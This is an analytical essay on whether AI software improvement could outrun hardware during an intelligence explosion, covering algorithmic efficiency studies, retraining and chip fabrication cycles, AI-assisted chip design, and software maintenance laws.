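The researchers replaced parts of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch to the modern network design, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. Even with estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total gain at this small scale was less than a factor of 100.

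To find the rest, the group trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The LSTM is an older network that reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward. The Transformer, the basis of today's language models, compares the words in a passage directly with one another. As training compute C grows, the avoidable part of the prediction error falls in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. Its advantage grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute.

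The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient in the smaller experiments. Its extrapolated advantage is about 77 times at the scale of 2017 and about 350 times at the scale of 2023. Later refinements to the Transformer hardly changed how steeply error falls with scale, so they help small and large models about equally.

Another gain that depends on scale came from balancing model size and training data better. Developers at first followed a rule from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which put too much of any increase in compute into larger models rather than more data. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 corrected this. The correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023, and by more at larger scales.

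Together with the smaller refinements, these gains multiply efficiency by 3,360 over the eleven years. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total when it is measured in logarithms, so that equal multiplications count equally. The remaining changes multiply efficiency by only about 2.6.

The total is uncertain because the researchers extrapolate from experiments roughly a hundred thousand times smaller than the training runs of 2023. Even with the result at the smallest scale held fixed, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485 to nearly 36,000. The changes that depend on scale still account for most of the gain in these checks.

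### What would remain if chips stood still

If the largest training runs stopped growing, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too. The MIT group calculated that models trained with about 10^16 operations became only about 20 times as efficient. That is less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring over ten years, so hardware may have improved faster than software at this scale.

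Software improves faster when compute is fixed at a larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the MIT study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold when compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold when compute was held at 10^18 operations. The average doubling time was about 13 months instead of 7, which is still faster than the 21 months for chip performance per dollar. However, most of the 155-fold gain came from one change, the switch to the Transformer.

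The choice of starting point can also make an unchanged method seem to improve. Suppose a laboratory keeps training larger models with the same method, a modern Transformer with a "mixture of experts" (a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text). The method seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but it remains twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who extended the 63% trend into a future without new chips would overestimate progress, because those gains depend on new chips.

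Forethought adds that the advantage of mixtures of experts probably depends on scale too. Other studies estimate this advantage at 7 or even 20 times, and find that it grows with compute. The MIT group's constant factor of two may therefore understate how much past progress depended on computing power.

Better training data may matter more than any of these designs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that most measured software progress might come from data quality. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared two changes since 2019, from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a later open model, and from GPT-2's training text to larger and better filtered collections. Data accounted for most of the gain, though they consider it naive to conclude that work on model design was much less important.

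The MIT experiments used the same data throughout, so they couldn't measure the gains from better data. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could keep improving its data. But Cunningham and colleagues expect only a one-time gain from better filtering of ordinary text, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute increased and eventually did harm. Data for later stages of training may have more room to improve, since AI systems could help design the tasks.

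The study also stops in 2023, before the first reasoning models, which learn partly by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model has to solve some of these problems before it can learn from its successes. Forethought therefore suspects that this method also works much better at large scale, but nobody has measured how much better.

Software progress has depended on scale in the past, but this doesn't prove that it must in future. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers whose computing power grew every year had good reason to look for methods that suit large models. Without new chips, developers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Forethought notes that each increase in scale may make new kinds of improvement possible, so an explosion that started with far larger computers could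 find more to improve than past progress suggests. Both arguments are reasonable, but there is no direct evidence for either.

### Whether better researchers could need fewer experiments

Tom Davidson and others who expect software to pull ahead reply, first, that negative values of ρ come largely from data on factories, which are a poor guide to research. A researcher without enough compute can redesign the test, whereas a factory worker without a machine may be able to do nothing. This is a good reason not to rely on the ceilings of 6 and 32, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher. The best available data on AI companies are compatible with both a very high ceiling and almost no gain.

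They also argue that small experiments can stand in for large ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a multiplier, x. If researchers can predict a frontier result from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same computing power is enough for a thousand times as many useful experiments. But human researchers already use small experiments, so a constant x doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, digital researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

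The MIT study is evidence that small tests can reveal a lot. Its final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an old type of Nvidia chip, but its estimate of the Transformer's advantage at the scale of 2017, a factor of 77, is fairly close to earlier estimates of 60 and 20 to 50. The same approach failed with the Kaplan rule, which came from experiments on models that were too small and was wrong about how much data larger models needed. According to Forethought, the two rules work about equally well at 10^20 operations but differ by a factor of ten or more at the largest scales. A laboratory that compared only their results below 10^20 operations would have had little reason to switch from the Kaplan rule.

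Better algorithms could reduce the computing power that experiments need, and the evidence for this is strong when the experiment stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Whitfill and Wu object that the same algorithms also improve the leading models, so an experiment near the frontier still takes the same fraction of the largest training run. If useful experiments have to be near the frontier, better algorithms don't allow more of them. With a fixed supply of chips, however, the largest training runs would stop using more computing power each year, so frontier experiments would at least stop needing more.

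The last reply is that more capable researchers would choose better experiments and abandon failures sooner. The evidence is mixed. Claude Mythos Preview chose the next step in a project better than human researchers more often than not, but choosing one step is much easier than planning a research programme. METR studied AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but had roughly stopped making progress by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

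The NanoGPT result comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence about AI agents. Experiments in the contest are small, and the agents' costs included the computing power for them. The agents probably lacked good ideas more than chips, which suggests that more capable researchers could get more from the same computing power. The result also shows that using more of today's agents wouldn't necessarily have that effect.

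### Programs that are cheap to test

Most software isn't an AI model, and most changes to it take little computing power to test. A programmer who speeds up a database or an accounting program can run it on a few examples, check the answers and time the run. If computing makes up only 1% of the cost of such work, a is 0.01, and even at a ρ of −0.4 the ceiling is 0.01^(−2.5), or 100,000 times today's pace. Some faults appear only when millions of people use a program at once, and finding them takes larger tests. But for most ordinary programs, a shortage of computing power for experiments would hardly slow digital programmers.

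Some parts of AI software, including the code that runs trained models, also take little computing power to test. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could therefore still run many more digital workers, while the models behind them improved more slowly.

Brain emulation falls between these cases. An engineer who rewrites the emulation code without changing what it calculates can test it with a short comparison against the old version. But simplifying the model of the brain may cause subtle damage, such as a slow decline in memory or judgement. Checking for this by running 100 ems for ten subjective years would take a thousand em-years of computing. In Hanson's economy, where wages are close to the cost of hardware, that would cost about as much as employing a thousand ems for a year. A large firm could afford this for an important improvement but not for every small idea.

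Emulation engineers would at least not face the growing computing demands of frontier AI experiments. A human brain stays the same size, so a full test would take no more computing each year, and every improvement in the emulation code would reduce the amount needed. Hanson expects this code to stop improving soon because he thinks ems would understand little about brains. More computing power for tests might help them understand more.

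## How fast each cycle can turn: retraining, chip design, fabrication and physical testing

More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but a three-month experiment still takes three months. Similarly, a second production line lets a chip maker produce twice as many wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, but doesn't finish any of them sooner. Every cycle of improvement includes some thinking, which digital workers can speed up, and some waiting, which they often can't. How far software could get ahead of hardware depends partly on how much of each cycle is waiting.

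### Generation time

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time from one improved system to the better successor it helps build. He takes the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time before one person, infection or fission gives rise to the next.

The research equation leaves out generation time and treats progress as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. Ord compares this feedback to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap. A continuous equation describes such short steps quite well, but in AI development the steps can last months or years.

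Suppose that a system starts at level 2, that each generation takes exactly three months, and that each new system's level is the square of the last. Over a year, the level rises from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. The first doubling takes three months, but during the fourth generation the level doubles every 11 days on average. This growth eventually exceeds any exponential, but the level is still finite on any given date, because the system has been through a finite number of generations and each has added a finite amount. If the level instead grew continuously at a rate proportional to its square, it would reach infinity on a definite date.

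Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period and the level rises without bound. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so the level stays finite at every date, however large each gain is. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, infinitely many generations fit into about a century, and adding just 1/n to the level each time is enough to reach infinity. Solomonoff's series of ever shorter doublings meets both conditions, but only if chip makers can keep shortening each generation forever.

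Ord considers that very unlikely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI system's changes to its own scaffold (the program that surrounds a model and manages its work). Better training methods take months to produce results, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, could take decades. The loops that take seconds can't sustain progress by themselves, because improving the scaffold soon stops helping if the model stays the same. If generations shorten to some minimum length and each one improves the system by the same percentage, growth speeds up for a while, settles into a fast exponential, and later flattens as the technology nears its limits.

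Progress can be fast even if each cycle has a minimum length. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year. Early measurements also wouldn't show where the minimum lies. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third is faster than exponential, but it could still reach a limit later.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows how the length of the development cycle limits the feedback from AI self-improvement. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, R, similar to the one for a disease. R compares how strongly a small gain in capability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, gains amplify from one development cycle to the next. More researchers or computing power can speed up the amplification, but its rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ,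 where τ is the delay before an improvement leads to a better successor.

If R is 1.5, gains take at least 1.7 cycles to double, which is about five months with a three-month cycle and about five years with a three-year cycle. So even if feedback is equally strong in both, software could improve faster than hardware simply because its cycle is shorter.

### Research that can't be divided

A large digital workforce could try to save time by dividing the work, but the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding researchers can't speed up research without limit. The usual research equation has no such limit. Its exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, but with enough researchers any pace is still possible.

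Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so Trammell counts it as "parallelization technology", meaning anything that helps people divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Software for coordinating teams of AI agents is another example.

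Trammell gives two reasons why AI research is hard to divide into parts that can be done at the same time. First, training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more chains to run side by side, but only faster chips or other technical advances make a single chain finish sooner. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Digital workers should find this easier than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this.

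Identical copies also share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers will eventually make AI researchers more varied than human teams, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains.

After AI takes over research, progress depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing supply of researchers, the usual equation still applies. If it falls behind but improves faster than the technology under study, progress still explodes, though more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

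In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse try a version of this idea, which they credit to Trammell. They normally set λ at 0.75. Ignoring the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, ten million times the research effort then speeds up progress about 180,000 times. In the alternative version, researchers take the easily divided tasks first, so each further task is harder to share out, and the same increase in effort speeds up progress only about 13 times. Both versions predict the same speedup from a small increase in effort today, so present data can't easily show which is right.

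Trammell thinks research has usually been limited more by the number of researchers than by how far the work can be divided, so history offers little evidence about how many researchers could usefully work at once. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making the NanoGPT language model cheaper to train, for a fixed time and finding the point at which extra agents stop helping. The experiment would be a good start for software, but for chips it would also have to include the time physical tests take.

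### How long retraining takes

The main delay in the software cycle is training a new model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for notable models has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010.

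Training runs are unlikely to keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a model must be ready by a fixed date, and a run keeps the chips and algorithms it started with. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T achieves an amount of training proportional to T·e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip price-performance 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year. The longest worthwhile run is then about 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI's median estimate is that runs will reach this limit in May 2027.

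If software began to improve ten times as fast while chips improved as before, the same formula would give a limit of about 32 days. A longer run would produce a model that was already out of date. Eth and Davidson argue more generally that the length of a training run is a compromise, and that rapid progress would push developers towards shorter runs.

A developer that uses efficiency gains to shorten its training runs gives up some of each improvement in capability to get the next one sooner. Eth and Davidson suggest that if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model.

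Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress. Tom Davidson's central estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers also have to halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two. The delay would be much greater if developers couldn't divide the training among enough chips to finish it faster.

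Davidson also built two simple spreadsheet models in which AI suddenly takes over research and software initially improves about ten times as fast as today. They calculate the time until capability becomes infinite, which in practice means the time until growth reaches some limit that the models leave out.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | Retraining, first run 100 days | Retraining, first run 30 days |
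|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The delays here are much longer than 20% because the first training run is still long when progress suddenly speeds up. If AI takes over the research gradually, developers will probably have shortened their runs by then. Davidson concludes that a full software explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training runs take three months.

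Even the longer times may be too short. In the spreadsheet with retraining, the AI system trains continuously and new algorithms help at once, so there is no minimum generation time. According to Ord's argument, a minimum would rule out the infinity, though software could still improve enormously before the minimum mattered.

Some improvements don't need retraining. Developers can write and test some changes to prompts, tools or scaffolds within a day, and Forethought cites estimates that selected changes of this kind improve performance as much as multiplying computing power by 5 to 30 would. Software could improve quickly between training runs, but once these gains ran out, the pace of progress would again depend on training.

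Engineers could improve the code of a whole-brain emulation without waiting for retraining, because the emulation's skills are already in the scan. They would still need to check that a simplified brain model causes no damage that builds up slowly. But an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would complete a test of ten subjective years in less than four days.

### From a chip design to a finished chip

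The hardware cycle has many more stages. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which describes an AI system for designing chips, lists those before tape-out, when designers send the finished design to be manufactured. The table adds the later stages.

| Stage | What happens | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the chip's main parts and how they connect | Thinking and simulation |
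| Logic design | Engineers describe the circuits in a hardware language | Thinking |
| Verification | Engineers check by simulation and proof that the description does what it should | Thinking and computing |
| Synthesis and layout | Programs turn the description into logic gates, place them and route the wires, while engineers correct timing, power use and heat | Computing and thinking |
| Wafer processing | A factory builds up the circuits layer by layer, coating, printing and etching each in turn | Physical steps in a fixed order |
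| First silicon and testing | Engineers test the first chips, and a serious fault means a new design and another pass through the factory | Physical tests, then more thinking |
| Volume production | The factory makes, packages and tests chips in large numbers | Number of machines and time per wafer |
| New factory | Builders put up the plant, and suppliers make and install its machines | Construction and equipment |

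Forethought's rough estimates, many months for new chips and years for a new factory, cover only the manufacturing stages. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a high-tech factory such as an electric-car plant takes one to three years to build, excluding permit delays. A chip factory needs machines that are much more specialised and is unlikely to be quicker.

The length of a hardware cycle depends on what is being improved. When Nvidia designs a chip for an existing manufacturing process, a factory can often start making it right away. When ASML improves its lithography machines, it has to build the new ones and install them in factories before they can produce anything. Research on basic materials can take even longer to affect a chip.

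Forethought expects hardware to progress faster than its slowest part, because chip design and lithography contribute more to progress than basic materials research does. Digital workers could also start with new designs for existing factories and later use their growing numbers to shorten the longer cycles. This seems plausible for the first few gains. But new designs can only make better use of the transistors a manufacturing process provides, so sustained progress would eventually need new processes and machines.

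### A faster engineer in the same factory

An em engineer who thinks a thousand times faster than a human can't make acid or plasma etch silicon any faster. An etching step that takes ten minutes lasts about a week for the em. If a batch of wafers takes three months, the em waits 250 subjective years. Hanson thinks its mind might be too inflexible to compete by then. A firm would more likely pause the em and restart it, or a stored copy, when the chips arrived.

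The firm would also work differently, because months in the factory would be scarce and engineering time plentiful. Ems could spend a subjective century, or about five weeks of calendar time, checking a design before sending it off. They could put many variants on the same wafers and prepare a response to each likely test result. This preparation might reduce the number of passes through the factory, though each pass would take as long as before.

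How much faster thinking would shorten a chip cycle depends on whether it can replace physical work. In a hypothetical 36-month cycle, thinking takes 18 months, and physical steps that must happen in a fixed order take the other 18. If engineers think a thousand times faster, their part takes about 13 hours, but the physical steps still take 18 months, so the cycle is only cut in half. At a hundred times human speed, the cycle would take only about five days longer than at a thousand times.

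MacAskill and Moorhouse get a much higher figure by assuming that thinking can partly replace physical work. They combine cognitive labour C with physical labour and equipment P as

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The weight of 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending in the United States. If C rises a thousandfold and P stays the same, research effort rises by a factor of 1,000^0.7, or about 126. Some of that effort is duplicated, so with λ at 0.75, the pace of progress rises by a factor of about 38.

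The table adds an intermediate case, which uses the constant-elasticity formula from the discussion of experiment compute, with a weight of 0.7 on thinking and a ρ of −0.4. The numbers for the fixed sequence measure how many more cycles fit into a year, while those for the other cases measure how much research effort rises.

| Speed of thought | Half the cycle is a fixed physical sequence | Thinking replaces physical work poorly (ρ = −0.4) | MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula |
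|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 25 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 14 | 126 |

The limit of 2 applies only if engineers need the same physical steps no matter how well they prepare. It fails if a better simulation replaces a test, if two tests can run at the same time, or if someone invents a faster way to process wafers. In real chip development, engineers can do all three to some extent, though they probably have less freedom in wafer processing than in testing.

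Both the factor of 126 and Forethought's fixed 60% share for thinking in hardware research depend on the assumption that more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. Taken literally, the formula implies that a thousandfold increase in thinking could maintain today's research effort with one ten-millionth of the laboratories, equipment and physical labour. That can't be right for chips, since engineers couldn't develop a manufacturing process with almost no test wafers. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that more thinking becomes less useful if physical inputs don't grow.

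The two calculations don't fully contradict each other, because one measures the length of a cycle and the other the amount of research. Digital workers might do far more research within an 18-month cycle and produce a much better chip. But if software took three months per generation and doubled in efficiency each time, it would improve 64-fold in those 18 months. A single generation of chips would have to be 64 times better to match it, which would use up most of the hundredfold gain Forethought expects from present chip designs.

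### What AI has done in chip design

AI systems already do some of the design work in the hardware cycle. Google's AlphaChip, which Azalia Mirhoseini and her colleagues presented in 2021, uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to place the large blocks of a chip. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI systems for chip design, reports that designs made with such systems have reached tape-out in industry, the stage when a finished design is sent for fabrication.

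Researchers disagree about how good AlphaChip's layouts are. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that older optimisation methods and commercial programs often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the group had used far less computing power and had not first trained the system on other chip layouts, as the method requires. Google's use of AlphaChip in its own products shows that the layouts work, but not that other tools would have done worse. Placing blocks is also only one step in a long process, so doing it in hours saves little time overall if verification and manufacturing take as long as before.

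Newer systems use language models and try to cover more of the process. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* found in December 2025 that no language-model agent had taken an industrial chip all the way to tape-out without human help. Agents communicated with design programs through text logs that were easy to misread, and few of their designs had been tested as real chips. The survey predicted that agents would handle whole blocks of a chip within three to five years and explore complete chip designs only later.

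Progress since then may have been faster. Design Conductor had built a fairly simple processor by about December 2025. Its developers then redesigned it around models released in April 2026, and they report that the new version built an accelerator, a chip specialised for running AI models, in 80 hours. If their report is accurate, agents can do in days much of the work that comes before manufacturing. However, simulation can miss faults that appear only in the finished chip.

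*Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) found that commercial AI agents do well at high-level synthesis, in which engineers describe a chip in something close to an ordinary programming language and a tool translates it into a detailed circuit description. The paper attributes this to the agents having learned from vast amounts of ordinary code and being able to improve the circuit description the tool produces. Many human designers have avoided this method out of habit and because they want precise control. The paper mentions OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, announced in August 2026, as a sign that industry is adopting the approach, but OpenAI hasn't released details of how it designed the chip.

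Better software engineers may therefore also make better chip designers, so a jump in programming ability could shorten the design half of the hardware cycle soon after it speeds up software. The factory half would then take up a larger share of the cycle. In the 36-month example, agents that work ten times as fast as people would cut the cycle to just under 20 months, of which 18 are physical work.

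### Whether simulation can replace physical tests

Digital workers would need fewer or faster physical tests to shorten the rest of each cycle. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulation to replace many experiments in fields such as materials science and robotics. When experiments are unavoidable, they expect AI researchers to spend the equivalent of millions of years of work choosing the most useful ones and analysing the data. Firms would also have a strong reason to run more tests in parallel, first with human technicians directed by AI and later with robots.

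These are reasonable expectations, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't measure how much time simulation saves. Simulators work best where engineers already understand the physics. Engineers can simulate how a circuit will behave in an established manufacturing process because that process has produced plenty of measurements. A new material or etching method lacks those measurements, so engineers have to make test wafers before they can trust the simulator. More laboratories could run these tests in parallel, but a test that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it.

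MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that slow fields needn't hold back technology as a whole, because overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics could advance quickly while particle physics waited for new machines. This argument doesn't apply well to chips, because every chip has to pass through each stage of the same process, and a better design doesn't make a slow factory any faster.

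The factories could also become faster. In Forethought's fastest scenario, a software explosion produces AI systems capable enough to shorten the hardware cycle considerably before software progress slows. As evidence that physics allows very short cycles, Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their total brainpower, within days. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can, and making flexible computers may take longer. Nobody has designed a chip factory that works anywhere near that fast, and anyone designing one would have to test their first ideas in today's slow factories.

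## Can software keep up with new hardware? Porting, maintenance and the limits of faster coding

A new chip is useless until programs can run on it, and some programs need a lot of work before they gain much from it. If digital workers sped up chip development more than this work, the newest machines would run software written for much older ones. Readers of Hanson's request for help raised this worry, using a video game as their example. How serious it is depends on what programmers must change in a program before it benefits from a new machine.

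### What a new machine requires of an old program

Software often doesn't have to be changed to run faster on new hardware. If a new chip carries out the same instructions as the old one at a higher speed, a twenty-year-old accounting program runs faster as soon as its owner installs the chip.

Other programs must be recompiled to use instructions the old chip didn't have. This is usually quick, but it can break code that worked before. The compiler researcher John Regehr explains that a better optimiser can make code run faster and so expose a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program run in a certain order. C and C++ compilers also increasingly exploit cases that the language leaves undefined, which can break programs that relied on a particular outcome. A firm that recompiles a program therefore has to test it again, even if nobody has changed the code.

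Clear boundaries inside a program limit the work of supporting new hardware. Godfrey and German (2013), in *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws*, report that device drivers, which operate particular hardware, make up more than 60% of the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Drivers connect to the rest of the kernel through a narrow interface and mostly don't depend on one another. Engineers can therefore support a new device by writing one more driver, and they need to know much less about the rest of the kernel than they once did.

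Redesigning a program takes far more work than recompiling it. Redesign became common when chip makers began to add processor cores instead of raising clock speeds. Suppose a program can divide 95% of its work among cores. By Amdahl's law, it runs 5.9 times as fast on 8 cores as on one, and 15.4 times as fast on 64. Having eight times as many cores therefore makes it only 2.6 times as fast. Recompiling won't help much, because someone has to find another way to do the 5% that can't be divided. If they reduce that share to 1%, the program runs 39 times as fast on 64 cores as on one.

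A firm that wants to use new chips to run more digital workers has to adapt only the programs that run those workers. A bank, for example, can leave its forty-year-old payment system unchanged and still run just as many AI workers on its new chips. AI models do most of their computing in a few routines, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. Brain emulation would probably be similar, since it would repeat the same calculations for billions of neurons.

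### Tuning code for an AI chip

Engineers have to fit these routines to each generation of chip, because a chip can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from main memory. A good routine loads blocks of numbers into the small, fast memory on the chip and uses each number many times before loading the next blocks.

The right block size depends on the chip. A hypothetical chip that performs 900 trillion operations a second and reads 3 trillion bytes a second must do 300 operations per byte to stay busy. Multiplying two square blocks with b numbers on each side takes 2b³ operations. At 2 bytes per number, loading both blocks means reading 4b² bytes. That gives b/2 operations per byte, so the blocks must be at least 600 by 600 to keep the chip busy.

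The next chip performs 2,700 trillion operations a second and reads 6 trillion bytes a second. To run at full speed, it needs to perform 450 operations per byte, which requires blocks of 900 by 900. The old blocks allow only 300 operations per byte, so the chip manages 300 × 6 trillion, or 1,800 trillion, operations a second. The old routine runs twice as fast as before without any changes, but leaves a third of the new chip's capacity unused.

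Real chips also differ in their number formats, in how much fast memory they have, and in how well they can load one block while multiplying another. These differences can greatly affect how fast software runs. FlashAttention is a widely used routine for the step in which a Transformer compares the words in a passage. According to its developers, the second version reached only about 35% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. In July 2024, nearly two years after Nvidia began shipping the H100, the developers released a version designed for it that reached up to 75%.

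AI systems already do well at speeding up code. The work suits them because a computer can check each faster routine against a slow but trusted version. But FlashAttention-3 could get at most a third faster on the H100.

Digital engineers could also start earlier, because a chip's designers know how it will work months before the factory delivers it. In the meantime, the engineers could write routines and test them on a simulator. Simulators are slow, and the final adjustments need the real chip. Still, the long wait for a better FlashAttention was probably due more to a shortage of experts than to the H100 itself.

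### Lehman's laws, Wirth's law and software rot

New hardware is only one reason old programs need work. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, put maintenance at about 70% of US spending on programs in 1977 and new development at about 30%. The figure is decades old, but it shows how maintenance can limit the savings from faster coding. If digital workers had made development ten times cheaper and left maintenance costs unchanged, total spending would have fallen by only 27%.

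In 1968, IBM asked Meir Lehman to investigate how its programmers worked. According to Godfrey and German, the programmers measured their productivity by the lines of code they wrote each day and the tests their code passed. Both measures were rising, but Lehman thought that productivity over the whole life of the product had probably fallen.

For some programs, a programmer can specify exactly what the program must do and then prove that it does so. Lehman was more interested in programs whose requirements depend on the world. Tax laws and operating systems change, and people want new things from a program once they start using it. He called these programs E-type, for "evolutionary", and over several decades he and his collaborators formulated eight laws about them.

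| Law | What it claims |
|---|---|
| 1. Continuing change | Users become less satisfied with a program unless developers keep adapting it |
| 2. Increasing complexity | A program becomes more complex unless developers work to simplify it |
| 3. Self-regulation | Measurements of a program and its development follow steady trends |
| 4. Organisational stability | Each release takes about the same amount of work |
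| 5. Familiarity | The amount of new content in each release stays constant or falls |
| 6. Continuing growth | Developers keep adding functions to please users |
| 7. Declining quality | Users see quality decline unless developers maintain the design carefully |
| 8. Feedback | Development is a feedback system with many loops and many participants |

Later studies cast doubt on the third, fourth and fifth laws. Open-source projects, for example, publish releases of very different sizes whenever their managers think it worthwhile. Lehman and his co-authors later explained that they meant "law" in the looser sense of the social sciences. But the reasoning behind the fifth law is still relevant to digital programmers. A team that adds too much at once risks losing its understanding of the program.

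The sixth law helps explain a complaint that the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth made famous in 1995, that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up. Developers add functions and layers of code because the hardware has room for them. If chips improve by 49% a year while the computation a program needs for the same task grows by 30%, the program runs only 15% faster each year. If that computation grows by 60%, the user waits longer every year. Wirth's law is a rule of thumb, and some algorithms have improved much faster than chips. Cheap programmers could also remove the sort of waste it describes.

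Hanson is more pessimistic than Lehman, whose laws imply that careful upkeep can preserve a program. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he argues that systems that adapt to one setting tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another, and he sees the same tendency in brains, species and product designs. He divides a system into content, which people can change without affecting the rest, and architecture, which they can't. An architecture becomes harder to change as engineers fit more content to it.

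Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, based on an interview with Hanson in August 2025, distinguishes rot from technical debt, the extra work that programmers' shortcuts create later. A team can fix the shortcuts, but rot builds up even in clean code because every new feature adds connections between parts. Ten parts can have 45 connections between pairs, and a hundred parts can have 4,950.

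The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees, and thinks that much old software becomes more flexible as people keep updating it. For example, Linus Torvalds wrote Linux for personal computers with Intel's 386 chip, and today it runs much of the internet and forms the basis of Android. Lemire suspects that programmers like to start again partly because writing code is more fun than reading it.

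Hanson replies that such systems last because their architecture still suits the problem. He thinks people mostly have to start over when a new environment needs a different architecture. Lemire himself mentions that some companies are replacing Oracle's database, which wasn't originally designed to run on thousands of servers.

Both are probably right about new hardware. In Hanson's terms, the code that fits Linux to a particular chip or device is mostly content, so Linux could move from one machine to another, but spreading a database over thousands of servers changes its architecture.

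### Which of these costs digital programmers remove

Programmers working on old code spend much of their time finding out how it works, often after the people who wrote it have left. Digital workers could read all of it, and an em firm could restart a stored copy of the original programmer. Labour would also be cheap enough to simplify the code, which human teams tend to postpone. Under Lehman's second law, a program that keeps changing grows more complex unless someone does this work.

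Fast rewriting would help even more. Hanson is sceptical about replacing a large system all at once, because the old system keeps changing while programmers build the new one. Many teams instead replace one part at a time, but he thinks this only postpones a complete replacement, and that very few systems last 40 or 50 years without one. If programmers change 2% of a system each month, a two-year rewrite can be nearly half out of date when it is ready, while a two-week rewrite will be about 1% out of date.

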